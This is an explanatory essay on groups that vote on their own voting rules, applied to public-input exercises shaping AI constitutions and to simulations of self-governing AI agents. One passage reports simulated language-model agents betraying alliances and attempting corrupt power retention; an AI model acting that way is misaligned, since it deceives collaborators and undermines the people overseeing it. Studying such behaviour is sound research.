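# Letting a Group Vote on Its Own Voting Rules

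## What it means to vote on the rules of voting

A group that decides things by voting needs rules for who may vote, how much each vote counts, and how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Some groups change these rules by the same kind of vote they use for other decisions. A few online communities and blockchain organisations work this way. This now matters for AI because companies have begun asking members of the public to help write the principles their models follow.

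Suppose a panel of nine people writes instructions for an AI model. They vote on one instruction at a time, and each needs at least five votes to pass. At their last meeting they voted on whether the model should give medical advice. Today a member proposes requiring six votes for future instructions. Five members like the idea and four do not.

With the same nine opinions, the proposal passes if it needs five votes but fails if the panel must meet the six-vote standard it is about to impose. Someone has to decide how many votes this proposal needs, and the panel's only written rule is about instructions. The members could apply the five-vote rule anyway, apply the proposed six-vote rule early, or agree on another number for questions of this kind. They could also ask the company that convened them, but that would give the company the last word on how the panel works.

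### The parts of a voting rule

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's votes or judgements into one decision. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, a mathematical study of rules that decide on their own replacement, Gafni (2025) treats such a rule as a function that takes a list of yes and no votes, one per voter, and returns a single yes or no. Nine members can produce 512 lists. The five-vote rule returns "yes" for 256 of them, or half, and a six-vote rule would do so for 130. The proposal in front of the panel would therefore change the result from yes to no for the 126 lists with five votes in favour and four against.

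The number of votes is only one of the things a member could propose to change:

- The *threshold* is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Today's proposal would raise it from five to six.
- A member's *voting weight* is how much that member's vote counts relative to the others'. Someone might propose that the chair's vote count double. The votes would then add up to ten and six would make a majority, so the chair and four allies would win where five members without the chair would lose.
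- The *counting method* covers what members put on the ballot and how the tally works. The panel now votes yes or no on a single text. It could instead rank three drafts of the same instruction.
- The *criteria* are the conditions, other than the tally, that make a proposal valid or let it win. A member might propose that no instruction go to a vote until someone has tried it out on the model.
- *Eligibility* is the set of conditions a person must meet to take part. The panel could decide that a member who misses three meetings loses the vote, or that the company's employees may not sit.

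These parts depend on one another. Suppose the panel grows from nine members to thirteen and leaves the threshold at five. Five members can now pass an instruction and a different five can pass its opposite, because five is no longer a majority.

### One level or two

In an ordinary decision, a group votes on substance, such as whether the model should give medical advice, while in a rule change it votes on the aggregation rule itself. *PolicyKit* (2020) presents software for governing online communities that makes the same distinction between "platform" actions, which are a community's everyday business, and "constitution" actions, which change how it governs itself. In one of its examples, a policy lets a majority vote change any policy, and a member proposes amending that same policy to add a quorum, or minimum turnout, of ten voters. Because the current policy has no quorum, three people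 voting two to one could require ten people to vote next time.

A group can distinguish ordinary decisions from rule changes and still use the same rule for both, which makes its constitution one-level. A two-level constitution uses a different rule, usually a stricter one, for rule changes. If the nine-person panel has a one-level constitution, today's proposal passes by five votes to four, and every later decision needs six votes, including a return to five. If the panel has a two-level constitution that requires two-thirds for rule changes, a common threshold and the one Gafni uses as an illustration, the proposal needs six votes and fails.

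Under either arrangement, a new rule takes over only if it wins by the procedure already in force for rule changes, regardless of what most members want. In a one-level constitution, that procedure is the rule being challenged. This requirement is central to Gafni's model. A rule that would survive every such challenge is called self-stable here, and whether a given threshold is self-stable is a mathematical question with some uncomfortable answers.

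### The case for a single process

When a group's rules don't cover how to change them, whoever holds the controls decides. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) gives several accounts of this from people who run communities. On the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, leaders mostly changed the rules alone. On Fandom, a host for fan-written wikis, a small group of officers changed them. Some Reddit communities gave members a limited role. The founder of one wiki returned after six months away, decided the rules were "too lax", and changed them without any discussion among the other administrators.

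A one-level constitution replaces that person with a vote. No outside authority has to approve a reform, and the people who live under a bad rule can fix it by voting, which they already know how to do. The panel's members are also the first to see when five-to-four decisions are causing trouble.

The second level may also give less protection than it seems to. Gafni points out that ordinary votes usually control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and that a majority holding those can make the stricter upper rule ineffective. Similarly, if rule changes on the panel needed seven votes, five members could pass an ordinary instruction telling the model to treat any instruction with fewer than six votes as optional. That would bring in most of the six-vote rule with two fewer votes than a rule change requires. Gafni allows that careful drafting can prevent this. The argument weakens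 the case for two levels, but it doesn't show that one level is safe.

In *Programmable Participatory Governance*, Montenegro (2026) builds a complete system of government around a single process. A citizen submits a proposal, citizens deliberate on it for a set period, a validation step checks it against constitutional and legal constraints, and then citizens vote. The proposal passes if turnout reaches the quorum and more than half the votes cast support it. Public bodies then carry it out, and for a limited time afterwards citizens can trigger a veto. Quorums, deliberation periods and the definitions of public roles go through the same process as every other decision, so a citizen who thinks a quorum is too high can file a proposal to lower it.

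Montenegro presents voting on the rules of voting as the answer to what the thesis calls the deepest objection to any reform of government: who decides whether the reform is working, and what comes next? Montenegro's answer is that citizens decide, through the same process they use for everything else. This answer rests on two older ideas. Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources, found that their institutions improve through practice. Friedrich Hayek argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people. If both were right, no designer can set a quorum correctly in advance, and a system has to let its users adjust it.

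The details are less tidy than the principle. The quorum varies from proposal to proposal, according to the formula

$$Q = Q_{\text{base}} + \alpha\sigma$$

where $Q_{\text{base}}$ is a minimum (0.20 in Montenegro's example), $\sigma$ is an impact score between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the quorum rises with impact. The score combines the money at stake, the number of people affected and how reversible the decision is. Nothing in it records whether the proposal changes the voting rules. Switzerland, which is Montenegro's main model, demands a double majority for constitutional changes only. Montenegro replaces that step with a sliding scale, so a rule change may turn out harder to pass than an ordinary decision, or easier.

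The group can also vote to change the weights inside the impact score. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible and $\alpha$ is 0.30. A proposal with an impact score of 0.5 needs a turnout of 350, and at that turnout 176 votes carry it. If those 176 people vote to make money the only factor in the score, a later proposal to cut the minimum quorum scores zero because it costs nothing. It then needs a turnout of only 200, and at that turnout 101 votes carry it. The other citizens could vote no or use the veto, provided they notice what is happening.

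Not everything goes through the pipeline, either. Montenegro concedes that a founding act has to set the system up. The validation step can reject a proposal before anyone votes on it, and it also produces the impact score, so whoever runs it has a say over both the agenda and the quorum. Montenegro also rules out compromise on five commitments, including that deliberation records are always public and that the framework governs itself. If a majority voted to make deliberations private, the system would have to break one of those two commitments.

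Montenegro's simulations run 100 rounds of voting at minimum quorums of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with simulated citizens who have no memory and do not adapt. These citizens never vote on the quorum itself, so the results don't show how a system behaves once its voters start changing its rules.

### Regress, entrenchment and capture

*Regress* is the problem that a rule for choosing rules must be chosen by a further rule, and so on. A one-level constitution stops the regress once it is in place, because the group uses each rule to decide on that rule's successor. But the panel had to get its five-vote rule from somewhere before its first vote, and Montenegro's founding act reflects the same need.

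*Entrenchment* means making it harder to change a rule than to make an ordinary decision. It protects good and bad rules alike from a temporary majority. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) is a specification and research programme for a blockchain whose votes can alter their own approval conditions. It lists as an open question whether the effect of entrenchment is "useful stability or harmful rigidity".

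*Capture* occurs when a subgroup gains control of a process and then shapes the rules to keep that control. Five members of the panel could vote the other four off, and if the panel still decided by simple majority, three of the remaining five could then remove two more. Every step would be valid under the rules in force at the time, which is why *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* treats a series of rule changes as a risk in its own right.

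### Why the amending process matters for AI models

A panel that writes instructions for an AI model may also influence its training, because developers use written principles in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, and Anthropic has another for its model Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and that it is the final authority on the company's vision for the model. Joe Carlsmith, one of its lead authors, said in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself, that Anthropic gives the document to Claude as guidance for helping to produce training data. Changing a sentence in the document can therefore change the data and the behaviour of models trained on it. Whoever controls the process for amending the text has some influence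 over how the model behaves.

It is harder to say how much influence the text has. In Carlsmith's account, a word like "ethical" means whatever Claude takes it to mean when it generates the data. Other choices about data and training methods also affect the result, and the public cannot see most of them. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text. Still, Carlsmith thinks amendments are important enough that companies should have to publish them within a short time. If a company replaced its long document with an instruction to do whatever the chief executive says, he argues, the public would find out and could protest. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the first question one asks about any constitution is how and when it will be amended. Carlsmith said that a very small number of people write these documents for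 now, and that it is unsettled which collective processes should eventually govern them. He prefers elected governments to focus groups, and a panel of nine is more like a focus group.

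## Which rules participants have been allowed to set for AI models

Since 2019 several companies and research teams have asked outsiders to help decide how an AI system should behave. Many people suspect that participants in these exercises supply opinions while someone else controls the rules. Three of the exercises are documented well enough to check this. In each case it matters who chose the participants, who set their voting weights and who decided which results to include. It also matters whether the *sponsor* (the company or public body that runs the exercise and decides whether to carry out its result) had to follow that result, and whether participants could change any of these arrangements.

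### Three exercises

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that can use it. Staff dispatchers had been choosing a recipient for each donation by hand, and a fifth of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The researchers built an algorithm to suggest recipients. To decide what it should favour, they recruited 23 participants from the donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff, and had each build a small model of their own priorities.

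A participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food. Software then estimated how much that person cared about travel time, poverty, the date of the last donation and several other factors. The fifteen people who stayed to the end also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and ten of them decided that the software's version matched their views better. For each new donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients and the algorithm adds up the rankings.

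In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a list of written principles, called a constitution, and trained a language model on it.

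OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about the same size, with participants in 19 countries. Participants looked at prompts where the best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each, explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then looked for conflicts between the rankings and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It did not ask participants to read the Model Spec or vote on it.

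### Who took part

The organisers decided this in all three exercises. At 412 Food Rescue, staff emailed their contact list, and the researchers accepted replies in the order they arrived, up to eight people per group. The people who eat the food did not take part, although they had the most at stake in how heavily the algorithm weighs poverty. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how the service works to judge its trade-offs. Employees of food pantries and shelters represented them instead.

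Anthropic and its partner hired a survey company to find a sample that matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography. They then kept only people who had recently talked or read about generative AI, because participants in pilots without this filter had sent in off-topic text. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the exercise, the organisers also considered recruiting through social media advertisements or groups such as Black in AI, and they decided internally which method to use.

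OpenAI required its participants to read English, which it lists among the survey's sources of bias. About a third of the participants lived in the United States.

There were practical reasons for these filters. But anyone a filter excludes can't vote against it, so participants would have had trouble correcting the eligibility rules even if they had been allowed to vote on them.

### How much each vote counted

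Lee and colleagues let participants set the voting weights. They raised the question in a workshop and in later interviews, and all but one participant thought that a person's weight should depend on their role. On average, the answers gave 46% of the vote to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers then divided each group's share evenly among its members. Only three staff members took part, so the effect on individual votes was large:

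| Group | Models | Share if all 23 counted equally | Share participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

A staff member's model counts for more than eight times as much as a donor's. Of the fifteen people who answered, thirteen gave staff the most weight, and fourteen, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last. They reasoned that staff run and understand the whole operation, while donors have nothing more to do once the food leaves their premises.

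A group that could set its own voting weights gave nearly half the vote to three insiders. That may have been sensible, but the setting may also have influenced the result, because the other participants came from the staff's contact list and the staff's answers were included in the average. It's hard to tell from fifteen answers at one nonprofit.

The participants also had no say in how to combine their answers. The researchers took the average, which is itself an aggregation rule. One person who assigns an extreme weight shifts an average more than they would shift a median.

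In the Anthropic exercise, everyone had one vote on each statement they saw. The organisers chose that rule and a scoring formula that gave some votes more weight than others. OpenAI's survey had no final vote to weight; researchers and AI models read the rankings and worked out what to propose.

### What counted as a winning result

In the Anthropic exercise, a statement had to pass three filters to reach the constitution, the first of which was moderation. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project agreed on the criteria beforehand, and the Collective Intelligence Project applied them alone. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicate or technically impossible to carry out. About a quarter of the statements, 275 in all, passed moderation.

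Some of the moderators' decisions were about substance. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that the model had no way to report anything. A participant might have replied that the company could give it one. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people can disagree with its decisions.

The second filter was a measure of agreement. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The organisers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying together the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

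$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. One supported by everyone in the first group and 72% of the second scores 0.72, although its overall support is the same if the groups are equal in size. The formula therefore favours statements that both groups like, and the organisers chose it to guard against a "tyranny of the majority".

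It also affects voting weights. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300, and everyone votes on a statement that both groups like about equally. One more "agree" vote raises the share who agree by 1/700 in the first group and 1/300 in the second, so each member of the smaller group moves the score more than twice as far. Participants can have good reasons to want this weighting, but nobody asked these participants whether they did.

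The third filter was a cut-off based on the length of the constitution that Anthropic's employees had written. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public too. This put the effective threshold at a score of 0.723. The median was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements cleared it. In the example above, 0.74 gets in and 0.72 doesn't.

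Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold, and they mention alternatives, such as keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more influence in training. The organisers also merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method, which needs instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X". They had supplied 21 example statements to start the process, including seven from Anthropic's constitution, but they doubt that the examples changed the outcome much.

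At 412 Food Rescue, the researchers chose which factors participants could weigh. They picked those that had come up most often in earlier interviews and had reliable data. They left out the type of organisation because it might hint at the race, gender or age of the people served and so invite biased answers.

The researchers also chose the counting method, the Borda rule. A model's last choice gets no points, the one above it gets one, and so on up to its first choice. The recipient with the most points goes to the top of the list. Participants mostly liked the rule when the researchers explained it, but three had trouble thinking of any other. One of them said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". We can't tell much from his approval about which rule he would have picked from a list.

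OpenAI's criteria are harder to determine because the survey measured disagreement with the Model Spec indirectly. Participants ranked a set of answers, and OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers based on its interpretation of the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

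The 80% figure depends on how that model interprets the Model Spec, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret it differently. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have voted for them.

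### Whether the sponsor had to follow the result

None of the three sponsors had to. The food algorithm shows a dispatcher its top twelve recipients, and the dispatcher decides. Nearly all participants approved of this. One staff member pointed out that a dispatcher might know a certain organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5%. The median trip also fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But the test assumed that the dispatcher always follows the algorithm's suggestion, so it doesn't show what happens when a person can overrule it.

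Anthropic trained a model on the public's constitution, which is more than a consultation usually leads to, and trained a second model on its own constitution for comparison. The two documents overlapped by about half, but the public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in one test and did as well as the other model in language and mathematics. Users found the two models equally helpful and harmless.

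Both were small research models, however. The Claude models that customers used at the time still relied on the constitution that employees had put together. Anthropic itself chose one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, and reported in 2024 that it had added the principle to that constitution.

OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally, then adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It distinguishes between clarifications, where participants wanted something the Model Spec already implied, and changes of principle, where they wanted something different. It also says that proposals were less likely to succeed at higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions, especially at the level of the company's own platform-wide rules. This is a kind of entrenchment, but with no threshold of public support that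 would guarantee a change.

Before the survey, in 2023, OpenAI paid outside teams to experiment with democratic ways of governing AI behaviour. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presents the programme as a search for innovation. OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 and said from the start that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being. One grant went to Recursive Public, a project involving the Taiwanese civic network vTaiwan and the London think tank Chatham House. The anthropologist Christopher Kelty uses "recursive public" to mean a public that maintains and modifies the means of its own existence, which is close to a group that votes on its own voting rules. The teams were free to design a process, and each team decided whether to give participants any of that freedom.

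OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions further pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which led to some changes in the February 2025 version. OpenAI also put that version in the public domain. Any group can now copy the text and amend it by whatever vote it likes, but OpenAI's models will still follow OpenAI's version.

By March 2026 the company had described how it revises that version. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose a change, and a broad set of people from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording. Public feedback can prompt a revision, as can problems found in testing, changes in safety policy and new products, but people outside the company have no right to propose or approve changes.

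Anthropic's current constitution for Claude also comes from inside the company, which is not obliged to put amendments to a public vote.

### Why sponsors keep the last word

OpenAI's main reason is that its survey could not capture everything that matters. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt without weighing one principle against another. Somebody ranking answers to a single political question has no reason to consider the effect of millions of people requesting persuasive messages aimed at particular voters. Somebody who approves of an erotic story may not consider children's safety or emotional dependence. The reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intends, and whether a change would conflict with work already under way. The participants, about 1,000 people who read English, were also a small and skewed sample of the people the models affect.

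Anthropic's reasons had more to do with training. The organisers didn't know how the method would handle a long, repetitive constitution, so they kept the public constitution close to the in-house one in length and style. This also made the two models easier to compare. Anthropic adds that it might not have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors.

According to Lee and colleagues, whether an organisation should keep control depends on what it wants. If it wants public input but also full control of the design, it can collect people's views and let its own designers interpret them. If it needs people's trust and continued effort, as a volunteer service does, they recommend putting participants' choices directly into the algorithm.

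These are good reasons for a sponsor to keep a veto over particular results, but weaker reasons for it to keep control of the procedure. OpenAI could have refused any change it thought dangerous and still asked participants to approve the wording of the others. Anthropic could have let its 1,002 participants choose between the consensus score and a simple majority, with the cut-off fixed at 95 ideas either way, without making the training riskier. Offering that choice would have taken more time and explanation, and the explanation would have to be good, judging by the participant who couldn't think of an alternative to the Borda rule.

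### How far the pattern holds

Participants in both company exercises controlled none of the rules, but those at 412 Food Rescue controlled one important rule.

Participants may have more power in projects outside the big companies. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects worldwide in which outsiders had some influence over an AI system. The most common forms were community-led projects, joint design and participation in governance. Some Indigenous language projects, for example, let the community decide who may use its data and on what terms, so it can turn a developer away, which no participant in the company exercises could do.

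We can't tell from the catalogue how common such power is. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for people to influence its decisions, and the searches were mainly in English and German. Mushkani also recorded how much influence participants had, but did not single out influence over how decisions were made. A community might have a strong say in what data a developer collects and still have no means of changing how its own meetings reach decisions.

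Participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend public money, provides another exception. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens helped set the weights of several "impact fields", and the algorithm used their answers to give each value a share of a virtual budget. These weights are a rule about counting, since they determine how far the result follows the group's deliberation and how far it follows individual votes. Like the food project, this case suggests that weights are among the easier rules to hand over, perhaps because people can express a view on them as a percentage.

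Blockchain organisations, some of which let members vote on the voting rules themselves, have had little influence on AI developers so far. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the links between blockchain and AI, found that decentralised governance had yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

| | Food donation (Lee and colleagues) | Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | 2025 survey (OpenAI) |
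|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants? | Researchers, from volunteers on the nonprofit's contact list | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, through a survey company | OpenAI |
| Who set the weights? | Participants; researchers averaged their answers | The organisers: one vote per statement, then a score based on opinion groups | Nobody; there was no final vote |
| Who decided what to include? | Researchers chose the factors and the Borda rule | The organisers chose the moderation criteria, the score and the cut-off | OpenAI chose the prompts and reviewed the proposals |
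| Did the result bind the sponsor? | No; a dispatcher makes the final choice | No; Anthropic used it for a research model | No; OpenAI adopted some changes and not others |
| Could participants change the rules? | They set the weights once | No | No |

### Control beyond feedback

Even if participants fully controlled the written constitution, the company would still make many decisions, such as which prompts to use in training. In Anthropic's method, a grading model decides which of two answers to a prompt better fits a given principle. Anthropic reports that its team used the same prompts for both constitutions and later decided this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of the prompts. A principle could therefore win the vote and enter the constitution but have almost no effect on the model.

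The second example is the balance between two kinds of training data. Early versions of both models were so cautious about harm that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. This decision noticeably changed the models' behaviour, but no principle in either constitution covered it.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say in such decisions too. They identify a collective choice at nearly every stage of an AI system's development, starting with whether to build it at all. Later choices concern the data and its labels, the model's design, the training objective, the principles for fine-tuning and the standard a system must meet before release. They think the public should influence infrastructure and objectives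 as well as give feedback on a finished model.

They treat an AI system as a function $f$ that takes a user's request $X$ and the stated preferences $P_1,\dots,P_n$ of everyone with a stake in the system, and returns an answer $Y$:

$$f(X,P_1,\dots,P_n)=Y$$

This lets them borrow tests from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. One such test, anonymity, requires a rule to treat all voters alike. A system that ignores everybody passes this test, so the equal treatment that Huang and colleagues offer as a point in favour of their process does not show whether participants had any influence.

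Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a more useful check is to compare the system's answer with the one it would have given without public input. If people prefer the answer given without their input, something has gone wrong. For thresholds, such as how much bias is acceptable before release, they point to median-based voting, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

Bachmann and colleagues also ask who should decide how much weight each group's views get. Different groups may deserve more influence at different stages, and they want the public to decide how much. Otherwise, they warn, technical arguments could override what people asked for. They suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers, but somebody would still have to choose the council's members and decide how it votes, so the question of who sets the rules would remain.

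The proposal has other limits. Bachmann and colleagues do not test any procedure on actual participants. They accept that many of the people affected are unlikely to be machine learning experts, and that advocacy groups or regulators might have to speak for them. Their formula also leaves out the company that builds the system because the company decides what $f$ looks like, but that control is itself the problem.

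In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to widen participation by building AI systems from models that outsiders supply. They contacted 236 academic researchers, received 61 language models and combined up to 32 of them into larger systems. The best combinations outperformed conventional models by up to 15%, and one of those conventional models had more than twice as many parameters as all 32 put together.

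Contributors to a system like this decide what to train their own model on and can withdraw it later, which gives them more leverage than a survey respondent has. But Feng and colleagues chose which 32 models to keep, based on test scores, and the 14 methods for combining them. In one method, models judge each other's answers, and a model that wins contests gains a reputation that gives its later judgements more weight. The contributors had no part in writing the rule that sets their models' voting weights.

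### AI agents that amend their own constitution

Some researchers have let AI agents write rules for themselves, without human participants. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, put six copies of a language model into simulated societies with a blank constitution. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments to add, modify or repeal a rule. An amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against it, and its text then went into the instructions that every agent read. The agents could not change this majority rule, because it was part of the simulation's software and amendments altered only the text. If they had voted to require two-thirds, the software would still have passed amendments by a simple majority. Similarly, one group adopted a minimum contribution with "automatic" deductions for anyone who fell short, but the simulation never made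 the deductions.

The agents' rules helped a little in a game where players choose how much to put into a shared pool. On a combined measure of wealth, survival and conflict, groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.376 and groups with no rules scored 0.336. A constitution optimised beforehand by a separate search process scored 0.472. It required agents to contribute everything and to spend their own tokens on punishing those who didn't. None of the 30 self-governing groups across three environments came up with that kind of punishment. Niranjani and colleagues think that a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members. However, 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties that some authority was supposed to administer, so they seem to have had no objection to sanctions as long as no agent had to spend tokens on them. When the researchers changed the game so that contributing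 destroyed value, groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536, and the optimised constitution, which still required agents to contribute everything, came last with 0.477.

In *NomicLaw*, a 2025 simulation, language models proposed rules for legal cases, argued for them and voted on each other's proposals. Some formed alliances and later betrayed them. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, another 2025 simulation, agents held elections and passed laws under several sets of institutions, which the researchers had chosen so they could compare them. Combining a written charter with mediated deliberation reduced corrupt attempts to hold on to power the most.

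## Choosing the first rule when there is no rule for choosing it

Participants in the company exercises got their voting rules from the organisers, and the simulated agents got theirs from the researchers. A group with nobody above it has to find its first rule some other way. It can't simply vote on one, because it would need a rule to count that vote.

### The regress

*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), an economic theory of constitutions, starts with a person deciding whether to let a group control something she now controls herself. She can't judge this until she knows how the group will make decisions, since a group that decides by bare majority is a greater threat to her than one that needs everyone's consent. But the group also has to choose its decision rule, whether by majority, by consensus or in some other way. She therefore needs to know the rule for that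 choice, then the rule for choosing that rule, and so on.

Suppose the nine-person panel set its five-vote threshold at a founding meeting, where five members wanted five votes and four wanted six. The proposal passed only if five votes were enough to set a threshold, and would have failed if six were needed. The four can fairly ask who decided that five were enough, and they can ask the same question about any earlier decision offered as an answer.

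Nobody has authorised the panel's first rule. The choice is also open to strategy, because members who can see which rule leads to which result will back the one that gets them the result they want. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1980 that people's preferences about institutions come from their preferences about outcomes, so those who lose under one set of rules have a reason to attack the rules. Kenneth Shepsle took this up in 1986. He argued that rules about agendas and committees can settle a dispute that would otherwise go on without end, but that one must then explain why the losers don't try to change those rules.

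Suppose five members of a nine-member panel want the model to give medical advice, four don't, and everyone knows that this vote comes next. If the threshold is five, the four would like to raise it to six but have only four votes. If the threshold is six, the five would like to lower it but are one vote short. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) shows that under any threshold that also governs its own replacement, people who know how they will vote on the substance can't pass a change of threshold that would alter the result. The panel's policy on medical advice then depends entirely on the threshold it started with.

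### Unanimous consent

Buchanan and Tullock's solution is to require everyone's consent to the first rule. A group can unanimously agree to make its ordinary decisions by majority, and much of their theory explains why self-interested people would agree to this.

The explanation uses two costs. *External costs* are what a person expects to lose through decisions that go against her. They fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because she can then block anything that would harm her. *Decision costs* are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the number of people who must agree, most steeply near unanimity. If $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ are the two costs when $k$ people out of $N$ must agree, she prefers the threshold $k$ that minimises

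$$C(k)+D(k),\qquad\text{where } C(N)=0$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that under a rule requiring $k$ votes a panel member puts her external costs at $3(9-k)$ hours of trouble and her decision costs at $k^2/4$ hours. Her total is 18.25 hours under a five-vote rule, 18 under a six-vote rule and 20.25 under unanimity, so she wants six votes. If bad instructions would hurt her more, raising her external costs to $4(9-k)$ hours, she would want eight.

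Members with different interests might still want different thresholds. The book's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* deals with this by assuming that people who choose a constitution don't know what position they will be in later. Each expects to win some votes and lose others, and weighs her likely gains against her likely losses over a long series of decisions. They could all accept majority rule, even though each knows it will sometimes hurt her.

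The chapter also allows compensation for anyone who would otherwise refuse. Its example is a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. A tax on the homeowners could pay for equipment to clean the smoke, and then everyone, including the factory's owners, might consent.

The same example shows why unanimity favours whoever gains from the status quo. The factory is already smoking and needs nobody's consent to continue, and its owners can refuse any deal that leaves them worse off, so the homeowners have to pay to stop the harm. The assumption about uncertainty is also weakest for people who already benefit, as the owners do. For example, a committee chair with a double vote knows what she would lose under equal votes.

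Even people who would gain from an agreement may hold out. Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a deal needs everyone's consent, each person's consent is worth as much as the whole gain, so each has a reason to conceal what she would accept and to press for more. Under majority rule, the others can replace a stubborn ally with somebody from the minority, but under unanimity there is no one to replace her with. Decision costs are therefore highest in the one case where the theory recommends unanimity.

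The American states had this experience in the 1780s. Their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, allowed amendments only if all thirteen state legislatures agreed. Congress had no power to tax, so in 1781 it asked the states for the right to collect a 5% duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and the plan collapsed.

In Barbera and Jackson's view, Buchanan and Tullock raised the question of how to choose the rule and then avoided it. That seems fair. Unanimous consent is a good test of whether a change of rules benefits everyone, but it gives a group little help when some members don't agree. The group also has to know who counts as "everyone" before it can apply the test.

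### When another vote would make no difference

A group could also keep asking which rule should choose the rule until the answer stops affecting the result. Suppose the panel has to pick one of three drafts, A, B or C, and can't agree which of three methods to use to count the rankings. *Plurality* counts only first choices. The Borda rule, which the food algorithm also uses, here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. *Anti-plurality* gives one point for a first or second choice, so the draft with the fewest last places wins.

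Seven members rank the drafts A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Plurality and Borda then choose A, while anti-plurality chooses B. The panel next votes on the methods, and each member favours those that choose the draft they prefer. The seven therefore rank anti-plurality last. Suppose four of them rank plurality first and three rank Borda first, while the other two members rank anti-plurality first, plurality second and Borda last.

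| Method | Draft it chooses | Method it chooses in the second vote | Draft that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A, by 7 to 2 | Plurality | A |
| Borda | A, by 14 to 11 | Plurality | A |
| Anti-plurality | B, by 9 to 7 | Plurality | A |

After the second vote, all three methods lead to draft A. The panel can stop there, because a third vote about how to count the second would not change the result.

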